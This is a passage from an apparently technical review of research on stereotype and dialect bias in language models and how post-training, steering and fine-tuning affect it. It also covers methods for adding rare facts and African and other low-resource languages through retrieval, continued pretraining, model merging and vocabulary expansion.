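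Fine-tuning itself also had large effects. On a scale from −1 to 1, OLMo's bias toward accepting faulty arguments because their conclusions are believable rose from 0.00 to 0.53 after its original fine-tuning, and T5's rose from 0.03 to 0.39. Itzhak and colleagues interpret this as fine-tuning bringing out tendencies already latent in the base model. Even if they are right, the choice of fine-tuning data can determine how much of a latent bias users see.

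### Does pretraining have to change?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that "effective debiasing requires interventions during pre-training", but their results do not establish this. They tested the post-training that developers had already given these models and did not try to remove the stereotypes they measured. A bias that begins in pretraining can still be repaired later. Wang and Russakovsky's image classifiers, for example, inherited biases that a better fine-tuning set could often overwrite.

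The sentence tests also miss much of how a model answers requests, which is what post-training is meant to change. A model can give "lazy" a high probability after "Italy is known for being full of" without telling a user that Italians are lazy. Yahia and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice test, but the two smaller OLMo 2 models strongly favoured particular answer letters, even after post-training, which could make a biased model look neutral. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the far larger models behind today's leading chatbots.

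Their experiment with pretraining data is another reason for doubt. They compared 25 models with a billion parameters each, trained in the same way on different mixtures of text. Some mixtures left out a source such as Reddit, some used stricter quality filters, and some combined two large collections, Dolma and DCLM, in different proportions. The models had broadly similar biases.

Leaving out Reddit brought the gender score closer to 50% on both tests but moved the two race scores in opposite directions. Mixing the collections had no consistent effect either. The StereoSet score was 61.0% with Dolma alone, 61.9% with DCLM alone and 63.5% with three parts DCLM to one part Dolma. Keeping only the top tenth of documents by quality raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

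These differences may be largely due to chance. Ten smaller models that differed only in their random seeds had CrowS-Pairs scores up to 3.9 points apart, and up to 19 points apart on the 72 pairs about physical appearance. A developer who changes the data and sees one type of bias fall by a few points should therefore repeat the run before crediting the new data.

The failure of the 25 mixtures to reduce bias shows that replacing one large web collection with another, or filtering it for general quality, is unlikely to be enough. None of the mixtures was designed to reduce bias, so the result isn't evidence against data chosen for that purpose. The argument for repairing stereotypes in pretraining is that they begin there, but these experiments don't include a successful repair at that stage.

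### Judging people by their dialect

A stronger reason to doubt post-training is that it may remove only the bias people usually test for. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that never mentioned race to look for bias against speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

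They adapted the matched-guise technique from linguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. To test language models, they used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into Standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to various adjectives. Because the two versions have the same meaning, a consistent difference must come from the dialect. What people write about also varies with dialect, so they ran a second test on unrelated tweets in each dialect and got similar results.

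When the prompt named African Americans, the adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with them were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt contained only the dialect, the strongest adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". A general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar did not adequately explain the results.

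The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models linked its speakers to less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. When the crime was first-degree murder, they sentenced 27.7% and 22.8% to death, respectively.

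To see what post-training changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI also trained on human feedback. They rated each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. When it used only the dialect, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. Human feedback apparently improved what the model wrote about a named group but did not change its implicit bias. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways too.

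Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers use data filters and human feedback to remove open racism because they know to look for it, but have no comparable measures for prejudice against a dialect. Other stages of training may worsen this prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that the dialect makes up less than 0.2% of documents in major training datasets, and that the reward models used in post-training tend to score it lower.

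The newest model in the 2024 study was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of bias in three later models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3. They asked each model to rate the same pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally gave the versions in African American English lower scores for good traits and higher scores for bad ones.

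Models showed more bias when they rated both versions of a tweet side by side than when they rated each version separately. The bias was measured with Cohen's d, the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences, for which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the separate ratings, d for how articulate a tweet was ranged from 0.59 to 0.69. DeepSeek-V3's average d across all traits was 52% higher in the side-by-side test, where it gave the standard versions an average of 3.3 for articulacy and the other versions 1.8. A system that ranks job applicants makes similar comparisons, so testing it on one application at a time could understate its bias.

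Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling the model which dialect each tweet was in often increased the bias in side-by-side ratings. Another study found that models respond more favorably when a prompt names the group, but Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect, so the two findings may not conflict. Post-training may teach a model not to insult African Americans without teaching it that their dialect is as good as any other.

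### Can post-training make implicit bias worse?

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. To test explicit bias, they asked whether the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". To test implicit bias, they asked the model to pair the same words itself. The other words concerned guilt and innocence or pleasant and unpleasant things.

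| Test | Unbiased result | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a stereotype about "black" | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairing "black" with the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training nearly eliminated the explicit bias but sharply increased the implicit bias. Sun and colleagues argue that the post-trained model interprets "black" and "white" in the pairing task as colours, so it doesn't apply what it has learned about avoiding racism. The model chose the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time when they replaced the two words with names associated with Black and White people. It did so 93.6% of the time when they stated that the words were colours, much as in the original test.

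They found support for this inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing task into a new prompt about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The answer shifted towards colour with activations from the post-trained model and leaned slightly towards race with those from the base model.

Whether this counts as racial bias is open to dispute, because many revolvers are black and a model that reads "black" as a colour might pair the words for that reason. Sun and colleagues count any association that a reader could plausibly take as racial, whatever its origin. That is a reasonable standard for text people will read, but it makes the increase from 64% to 91% weaker evidence that post-training increased the model's bias against Black people. The result with names suggests that post-training worked fairly well when the model detected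 that the subject was race. Dialect is a harder case, because nothing in the sentence has an innocent second meaning.

Their fine-tuning experiment is among the better evidence that post-training can reduce implicit bias. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on only 431 examples. Each paired an ambiguous question about "black" and "white", such as whether the two receive the same consideration at work, with an answer that treated it as a question about race. The model's stereotyped choices fell from 97.3% to about 42% on pairing tasks not seen in training, and explicit bias also fell.

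Fine-tuning only layers 1 to 20 of the 32 worked best, while fine-tuning only the later layers left implicit bias at 58.7%. Training the later layers or all 32 layers also made the model worse at following instructions. It failed to give a clear answer to about 17% of questions in the explicit tests, compared with 4% after training only the early layers and 0.7% before fine-tuning. Some of the apparent fall in explicit bias may therefore be due to the lack of clear answers.

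A few hundred examples were enough because the researchers knew exactly which misreading to correct. The repair covers two words, and the researchers did not show that it would help with dialect, names or other signals of race.

### Training a model to treat two dialects alike

Kondapally and colleagues tried a more general repair, counterfactual fine-tuning, which trains a model to give the same answer when only an irrelevant detail changes. They recorded the scores Llama 3.1 8B gave each tweet in Standard American English, then used LoRA to train the model to give the same scores to both versions of the tweet.

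When the model rated tweets separately, the effect size fell for half of the 12 traits but rose for some of the others. When it rated them side by side, the results were mixed, and the bias grew for many traits. The training examples were all separate ratings, and the model apparently did not learn a general rule that dialect is irrelevant. An instruction to ignore dialect sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but its effects varied more between runs.

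Refusals make the result harder to interpret. Before fine-tuning, the model declined to rate around 40% of tweets in the separate test. Afterwards, it declined about 5% of those in African American English and 3% of the others. The scores from before and after may therefore cover different tweets, which could account for part of the change in bias. The original model also often gave different scores when asked to rate the same tweet again.

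Matching the scores is a limited goal because, as Kondapally and colleagues acknowledge, the scores could match superficially while the source of the bias remains. Using the standard version's scores as the target also makes one dialect the reference for the other. They chose those scores because they were less negative, so the repair should improve results for the disadvantaged group instead of worsening them for the other group.

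### Steering the activations

Activation steering is an alternative to post-training that leaves a model's weights unchanged and instead alters its behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it runs. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applied it to a different form of dialect bias, in which a model continuing a text in African American English switches to Standard American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, most of the models tested preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

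The researchers ran 7,000 pairs of texts through each model, subtracted the activations for the standard version from those for the African American English version, and averaged the results. This gave them a direction in each layer that represents the difference between the dialects. They used a noise-and-restore test like the one for stereotypes to find the four layers that most affected the choice of dialect, and added the direction in those layers. They compared this with LoRA fine-tuning on examples whose continuation matched the dialect of the opening. The table shows how often each model chose African American English to continue a text in that dialect.

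| Model | Unchanged | LoRA fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32B) | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering improved every model by 18 to 24 percentage points, about twice as much as fine-tuning. The models continued standard-dialect texts in the same dialect 73% to 89% of the time, nearly as often as before. Even after steering, they matched African American English less reliably than the standard dialect. Three native speakers on the research team, who did not know which continuation was steered, judged the steered one a better match for African American English in 73% of 200 cases and the original in 10%.

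Steering also made the models more likely to detect the same sentiment in both versions of a tweet. For Llama 3.1, agreement rose from 51% to 65%, and for Phi-4 from 74% to 86%. Steering showed little sign of harming general knowledge or mathematics, but Phi-3 became noticeably worse at predicting standard text.

These tests don't measure stereotypes about the people who speak the dialect. A model could continue a text in fluent African American English and still rate its author as lazy. Matching the user's dialect also isn't always welcome, since the paper cites research in which Black users wanted to choose when a model writes that way. A product could offer steering as a setting if its developer can access the model's activations, but companies that only rent a model usually can't.

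Fine-tuning sometimes works better than steering. When Sun and colleagues replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with ones that clearly referred to race, the model's stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, while fine-tuning cut them to about 42%. The two studies measured different biases and trained on different examples, so a developer would have to try both methods.

### Why classifiers and chat models give different answers

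The finding that biases mostly come from pretraining seems to contradict Steed and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning data explained most of the bias in their occupation classifiers. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in how often the classifier recognised women in that occupation relative to men. A large reduction in the base model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%. A version of RoBERTa with no pretraining had similar gaps across occupations, although it was less accurate overall.

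Part of the explanation is how much of the model's behaviour the fine-tuning data covers. The occupation classifier learned from hundreds of thousands of biographies and could give only 28 answers, so every example taught it about the decision it would later make. A chat model's post-training covers thousands of kinds of request, and few examples are likely to concern any particular stereotype. Where the examples don't address a stereotype, the model relies on associations from pretraining.

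The studies also measured different things. Steed and colleagues counted a classifier's mistakes, while Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of sentences. This can't be the whole explanation, because Steed and colleagues also measured the stereotyped associations inside their models after fine-tuning and found that those too depended mostly on the fine-tuning data. Enough narrow training can apparently change the associations themselves.

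Pretraining still limited what simple changes to the classifiers' fine-tuning data could do. Steed and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to tasks other than classification or to bias against African American English.

The distinction depends on how the model is used rather than on the model itself. A company that uses a chat model to screen job applications has in effect built a classifier. It can fine-tune the model on carefully labelled applications, then test it by writing the same application in two dialects and comparing the decisions. If the product will rank applicants, both the training examples and the tests should be rankings, because a repair that works on single texts may fail on comparisons. The developer of a general assistant can't list every decision that users will ask for. Post-training can still correct specific faults found in testing, as it did with 431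 examples for "black" and "white", but success on one test is weak evidence of how the model will respond to hints of race that the developer hasn't tested.

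## Supplying knowledge and languages a model lacks

Some gaps exist because a model has learned too little, whereas post-training against stereotypes tries to suppress something it has learned. For example, a model may not know who founded a town in Malawi, or may be unable to write a correct sentence in the language people speak there. The right repair depends on whether the knowledge is absent from the model's weights or present in a form the model can't use.

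### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much a fact's frequency in pretraining data affects whether a model answers questions about it correctly. For each quiz question, they counted the pretraining documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

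People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of the documents directly by training a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions with many relevant documents in the original training data, but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model usually got them wrong too. The second model trained on about 30% less text, which may explain a small part of the fall.

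They doubted that collecting more web text would help much, because facts that were rare in one of the five large text collections they compared were usually rare in the others (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). Larger models knew more rare facts, but accuracy rose so slowly with size that they estimated a model would need over a quintillion parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

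Newer models have made that estimate look too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text leading up to the fact and checked whether it could supply the fact itself. They then asked about the fact in both directions without the article, for example where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

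GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts without first writing out some reasoning. Models stored rare facts at a rate only a few percentage points below popular ones, but the difference in recall often exceeded 25 points. When they reasoned first, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

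The definitions account for some of this difference. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four questions. Developers are also especially likely to include Wikipedia in training data. A leading model may still lack facts about a community whose history hardly appears on the web. But when a fact does appear there, a wrong answer is no longer good evidence that the model needs more data.

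### Why a memorised fact can be out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can memorise a fact and still be unable to answer a question about it. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They pretrained small language models on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people. Finally, they asked the same kinds of question about the other half, which a model could answer only by using what it had learned from the biographies.

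Every model memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Whether it could answer the questions depended on how many versions of each biography it had seen.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, worded differently but in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five, worded differently and in different orders | 96.6% |

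A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it. If a woman's employer always follows the same sentences about her birthday, university and subject, the model can predict the employer from those sentences without linking it to her name. A question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" gives her name but leaves out those sentences, so the model can't use them to answer. When the order and wording vary in training, only the name is always present, so the model learns to predict the employer from the name.

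Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. When the model had been pretrained on one version of each biography, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. When the model had been pretrained on five varied versions, the classifier was almost always correct even before the biography had mentioned any of the six facts. With only one version, fine-tuning did not solve the problem, even with larger models, longer training and many fine-tuning settings, including changing every weight.

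Two changes to pretraining helped. The first was to have another language model rewrite the text in several ways. The rewriting model doesn't need to know the facts, because they are already in the text. The second was to mix questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining, which raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. That experiment used four times as many question-and-answer entries as biographies, far more than any normal training set would contain.

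When the training data included many varied biographies of some people, the model also became much better at answering questions about people who had only one. Varied text about other groups may therefore help a model learn about a group with little written about it, provided the texts follow a similar pattern.

These were small models trained on artificial text, and real web pages vary much more. But the explanation fits what Calderon and colleagues found in leading models, since a rare fact is likely to appear on few pages and in few wordings. It also suggests that before looking for new sources, developers could try the cheap option of rewriting the text they already have about a group and using it in continued pretraining.

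### Teaching facts by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts if it trains on them directly, but it works much better when the model can already produce them some of the time. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama 3.1 8B the official codes for 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (poor coordination). Before training, they asked the model for each code 50 times and counted a term as partly known if at least one answer was right. This applies the sampling test for response coverage to single facts.

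Before fine-tuning, the model's most likely answer was the right code for 2.8% of the terms. The researchers then fine-tuned it with LoRA for 20 epochs (passes through the data), using five phrasings of each question. By the end, it had learned 98.4% of the partly known terms and 69.7% of the unknown ones. The partly known terms took 2.9 epochs on average and the unknown ones 11.4. These figures count a term as learned once the model first gets it right, so the model may have forgotten some of them later.

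Fine-tuning did add new facts, but slowly and one at a time. In a second experiment, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on the codes of 400 genetics terms and tested it on others. Of the 379 untrained codes it had got wrong, it learned only 22, mostly ones it already partly knew. It also got 24 of the 43 codes it had known at the start wrong at some point during training. Codes included in the training data were about 90% less likely to be lost, so a developer who fine-tunes a model on new facts should also include important facts it already knows.

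Training on obscure facts can also teach a model to guess. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on either the better-known or the lesser-known half of several sets of questions. Although the answers in both halves were correct, models trained on the better-known half scored 4 to 7 percentage points higher on new questions, depending on the test, than those trained on the lesser-known half. They did about as well as models trained on both halves.

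Ghosal and colleagues argue that a model can lower its training error in two ways. When asked for a famous person's occupation, it can look up what it has stored about that person. If it has stored little, the easiest way to lower the error is to pay less attention to the name and give a common answer, such as "actor". It may then do the same for people whose occupations it had stored. They proved that this can happen in a very simple one-layer model, and the results from the two larger models are consistent with this explanation.

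Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand questions about little-known people from a neglected group could therefore make it less accurate about that group. If the facts about these people are already in the weights, fine-tuning on well-known facts may be a safer way to teach the model to retrieve them. If they aren't, the developer can add varied text about them in continued pretraining or supply them as needed at inference time.

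### Looking facts up

Retrieval supplies facts without changing the model's weights. When a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages in a chosen collection and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The developer can correct or add a fact by editing the collection.

Kandpal and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo, a family of models with up to 20 billion parameters. Adding the Wikipedia passage containing the answer raised accuracy dramatically, most of all for rare facts. The usual pattern reversed, and the models did best on questions with the fewest pretraining documents, as people had. In practice, the system has to find the passage itself, so the researchers also tested BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives more weight to unusual words. With BM25's top three passages in the prompt, the models were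 still more accurate than without retrieval at every level of rarity, and again gained most on rare facts.

BM25 was slightly worse at finding passages about rarer subjects, so retrieval narrows the gap but doesn't quite close it. Retrieval also can't find what nobody has written down, so a developer who wants better answers about a neglected group may need to work with people from that group to build a collection. A few thousand good pages could be enough, far fewer than pretraining requires. Retrieval is less useful when the model lacks something it needs in every answer, such as a language, because a model that can't read Hausa gains little from a page in Hausa.

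### Continued pretraining for African languages

The clearest evidence on adding languages comes from *AfriqueLLM*, in which Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted several open models to 20 African languages. They continued pretraining the models on about 25 billion tokens (words or parts of words). About 18.5 billion were in the African languages and 4.3 billion were in English, French, Portuguese and Arabic, included so that the models would not forget those languages. They repeated the text in the scarcer languages several times. For example, they used their 93 million tokens of Oromo about four times.

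They then added a billion tokens each of computer code and mathematics, both scarce in these languages. They also used GPT-4.1 to translate 324 million tokens of documents and mathematics problems with worked solutions into 17 of the languages.

The table compares the stages for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. All scores are for the African languages in the training data.

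| Model | Translation | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base model | 36.0 | 9.3 | 33.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned by Google | 31.9 | 14.3 | 34.4 |
| Base model, continued pretraining on ordinary text | 62.7 | 10.7 | 35.4 |
| Base model, continued pretraining on the full mixture | 63.2 | 14.8 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base model | 52.5 | 24.1 | 48.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned by Google | 47.8 | 36.5 | 46.8 |
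| Base model, continued pretraining on ordinary text | 65.8 | 23.8 | 46.7 |
| Base model, continued pretraining on the full mixture | 66.2 | 30.9 | 48.5 |

Translation depends most on knowing the language, and only continued pretraining improved it. Google's instruction tuning made translation worse at both model sizes. Continued pretraining raised the smaller model's score from 36.0 to about 63, well above that of the unadapted model three times its size.

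In mathematics, by contrast, the instruction-tuned 12B model scored 36.5, higher than any 12B model that Yu and colleagues adapted. Training on ordinary text in African languages didn't improve the 12B model's mathematics, and the full mixture gave only about half the improvement that instruction tuning did. Most likely, the 12B model already understood the questions fairly well, and post-training improved how it worked through them.

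The adapted models had no instruction tuning, because good instruction data in African languages is scarce. Developers would normally combine the two stages, so this comparison doesn't show that instruction tuning is the better repair for mathematics. Other adapted models also did better. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and 14B scored 39.7 and 45.0 in mathematics after the same continued pretraining, although Yu and colleagues tested them with different software, so the scores aren't exactly comparable.

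General knowledge barely changed in either model size. Each test question has four options, so guessing would score 25, and the smaller model stayed only about 10 points above that. Learning to read a language evidently teaches a model little of the knowledge people express in it.

### Choosing a model to adapt

Yu and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability matters more than its prior knowledge of the target languages when choosing which model to adapt. Across seven tests in African languages, Qwen 3 8B initially averaged 33.5 and Gemma 3 12B averaged 54.8. After continued pretraining, the two were about level at 59.1 and 58.8. Qwen 3 14B rose from 40.3 to 63.6, overtaking the unadapted Gemma 3 27B at 60.7. Prior knowledge still helped with translation, the one test on which the adapted Gemma models beat Qwen models of similar size.

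The adapted models got worse at some things they could already do. In English, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68.1 to 60.6 and Gemma 3 12B from 76.9 to 71.2, even though the training mixture included English text. Qwen 3 8B lost nothing in English but about three points in French. A developer who measures only the gap between languages could miss this levelling down, so it is worth also testing the languages the model already served well.

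Adaptation barely changed scores in languages left out of the training data. Yu and colleagues adapted Qwen 3.5 4B to 20 languages and tested it on five others, including Wolof and Luganda. The average score for those five was 32.3 before adaptation and 32.0 after. When they added text in 30 more languages, including those five, their average rose to 48.6, and the average for the original 20 stayed at 58.3. A developer therefore can't rely on training a model on Swahili to improve its performance in a smaller language nearby.

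Yu and colleagues also compared continued pretraining with fine-tuning for translating health documents between English and five African languages. Other researchers had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 4,060 such documents. Yu and colleagues applied continued pretraining to the same base model, using none of those documents.

| Llama 3.1 8B | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.9 | 42.6 |
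| Fine-tuned on health documents | 47.8 | 68.0 |
| Continued pretraining | 58.5 | 57.3 |

Continued pretraining worked better for writing in the African languages, while fine-tuning worked better for translating them into English. The base model could already write good English, so a few thousand examples were apparently enough to teach it to use what it understood of the other languages. Writing in a language probably takes much more exposure to it. Fine-tuning still more than doubled the score for translation from English, so it is worth testing first if a product needs only one narrow task.

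### Combining language training with instruction tuning

Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, added the instruction tuning that the African models had lacked. They adapted Gemma 3 to Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and separately to Māori. For each language, they proceeded in four steps:

1. Collect web text in the language, have a large language model clean and rewrite it, and add English text and machine translations of educational English pages.
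2. Continue pretraining the base model on this mixture, which had 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori.
3. Fine-tune the result on instructions and answers in English and the target language, most of the latter machine-translated.
4. Merge the result with Google's own instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3.

Merging needs no further training. It treats each stage of training as a set of changes to the base model's weights and adds the changes together:

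merged model = base + α × (instruction-tuned − base) + β × (language expert − base)

Here α and β set how much of each change to keep. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in Google's instruction-tuned model and 0.47 in the language expert. If α and β are both 1, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53. The method works only if both models started from the same base, because otherwise their weights would not correspond.

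The table compares Google's instruction-tuned models with the merged ones in Chichewa. The knowledge questions were translated by professionals.

| Model | Translation into Chichewa | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned by Google | 25.4 | 11.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, merged | 48.9 | 30.0 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned by Google | 37.9 | 37.6 | 55.0 |
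| Gemma 3 12B, merged | 49.4 | 40.8 | 66.2 |

The combination improved every score, including mathematics, but the 12B model's gain in mathematics was only eight of 250 problems and could easily be chance. Zamir and colleagues report that the merged models kept their English performance, which suggests that merging can avoid some of the losses in *AfriqueLLM*.

In a test on the 4B base model, ordinary web text in Chichewa raised the average score from 40.0 to 48.8, which was most of the total gain. Rewriting the text and adding English brought this to 49.6, and adding machine-translated pages brought it to 51.8. Many of the test questions were also machine-translated, which may favour a model trained on similar text, so the gains on the professionally translated questions are more trustworthy.

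### Fine-tuning in several languages

If a model already knows a language reasonably well, translating the fine-tuning data may be enough to improve a particular skill. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *English is Not All You Need* with 220 fine-tuning runs. They trained five base models of up to 8 billion parameters on two tasks, school mathematics and API calling (writing a correctly formatted command to another program), using 22 mixtures of one to ten languages. The examples were the same in every language, only translated, so adding a language added no new problems.

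The simplest comparison is between training in English alone and in English plus one other language. The table shows the median change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Language tested | API calling | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The added language | +9.3 | +8.4 |
| Other languages not in the training data | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| English | +0.9 | +3.4 |

Adding the second language improved results even in English in three-quarters of the comparisons. But it also doubled the number of training examples, and Dhaliwal and colleagues did not compare mixtures with the same total amount of data, so some of the gain may have come from extra training on the same problems.

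Adding more languages generally helped further or did no harm. The exception was the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which got slightly worse at API calling once the mixture included more than four or five languages, perhaps because it was too small to handle them all.

Dhaliwal and colleagues then tested whether training on a varied mixture of languages could replace training in the target language. They compared models trained on nine languages other than the target with models trained on two languages, including the target. For widely used languages such as Spanish and Japanese, the nine-language models always did as well or better. For Bengali and Swahili, they matched the two-language models in 62.5% of cases and never beat them. A developer who can't translate data into every language should therefore prioritize those that have little text and differ most from the rest.

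These results are consistent with the finding that continued pretraining barely helps languages outside the mixture. The models in this study had already been pretrained on many languages, and fine-tuning taught them a skill to use in those languages. Such a skill has much less to build on in a language like Wolof, which the African models could hardly process before its text was added.

### How a tokeniser can handicap a language

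Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary from the pieces that occur most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in a rarer language break into fragments of a few letters or less.

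Suppose an English sentence takes 20 tokens and its translation takes 60. A user who pays by the token pays three times as much for the translation, and the model can take in only a third as much text at once. Generating an answer also takes about three times as long. Zamir and colleagues point out that speakers of underrepresented languages already face higher costs and delays for this reason. The model may also learn less from the same amount of text, because it must infer words' meanings from fragments that also appear in unrelated words.

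Fine-tuning normally leaves the tokeniser as it is. Vocabulary expansion adds tokens for the neglected language, usually in three steps:

1. Build a vocabulary from text in that language, and add the pieces that the model's own vocabulary lacks.
2. Give each new token an embedding (its list of numbers).
3. Continue pretraining on text in the language, so that the model learns to use the new tokens.

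The second step matters because a new token has no meaning to the model at first. The simplest option is to start with random numbers. *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages* (Zheng, 2026) starts from related English tokens instead. The method uses a bilingual dictionary to place words from both languages in a shared space where words with similar meanings are close together. It then finds the English tokens closest to each new one and averages their embeddings, giving more weight to closer matches. For example, a new token for "boat" might start as 60% of the embedding for "boat" and 40% of that for "ship".

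Zheng tested this on seven languages, each with between 1 million (Manx) and 304 million (Sinhala) tokens of text. Compared with a random start, his method improved part-of-speech labelling by 0.5% and name recognition by 2.6%. He used multilingual BERT, an old, small model that doesn't write text, so the gains in a modern chatbot could differ. Both versions had the new tokens, so the experiment also doesn't show how much adding them helped.

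The technique scales to large modern models. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) more than doubled the vocabulary of two language models, from 131,072 to 266,440 tokens, and used continued pretraining to teach them the new tokens, which in this case represented images and sound.

### Training on many languages from the start

A developer who trains a new model can choose both the tokeniser and the mix of languages. Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. Its developers trained the first versions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from scratch on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. *Apertus* (2025) describes their evaluation in 94 languages, with particular attention to African and Eurasian ones.

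Zamir and colleagues included the 8B version in their tests, which allows a rough comparison with continued pretraining. The table shows the average scores of base models.

| Base model | Chichewa | Māori |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 32.7 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3 | 36.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 38.3 | 37.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.0 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B with continued pretraining | 51.8 | 47.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.7 | 44.9 |
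| Gemma 3 12B with continued pretraining | 57.3 | 51.8 |

Apertus did better than the other two 8B models, clearly in Chichewa but only slightly in Māori. However, a model half its size beat it by 10 to 14 points after continued pretraining on less than a billion tokens. Zamir and colleagues could concentrate on one language, while a training run that covers 1,000 languages can devote only a tiny share to most of them.

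The models differ in too many other ways for this to be a clean test of the two approaches, and Apertus offers breadth that a model specialized in Chichewa can't. Still, these results give no reason to train a new model to repair a gap in one language if a capable open model and a few hundred million tokens of text are available. The Apertus team also improved its own models through continued pretraining instead of starting again. Xu and colleagues trained the 8B model on 4 trillion more tokens and the 70B model on 2 trillion more. After further post-training, the new versions did better than the old ones on nearly every test.

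### Languages with very little text

Some languages have too little text even for continued pretraining. Zamir and colleagues put the minimum at about 5 million words, counted in FineWeb2, a filtered collection of web pages in over 1,000 languages. They recommend continued pretraining for languages with 5 million to 2 billion words, and lighter fine-tuning for those with more. These boundaries are rough, and a filter that discards dialect or informal writing can make a language appear to have less text than it does.

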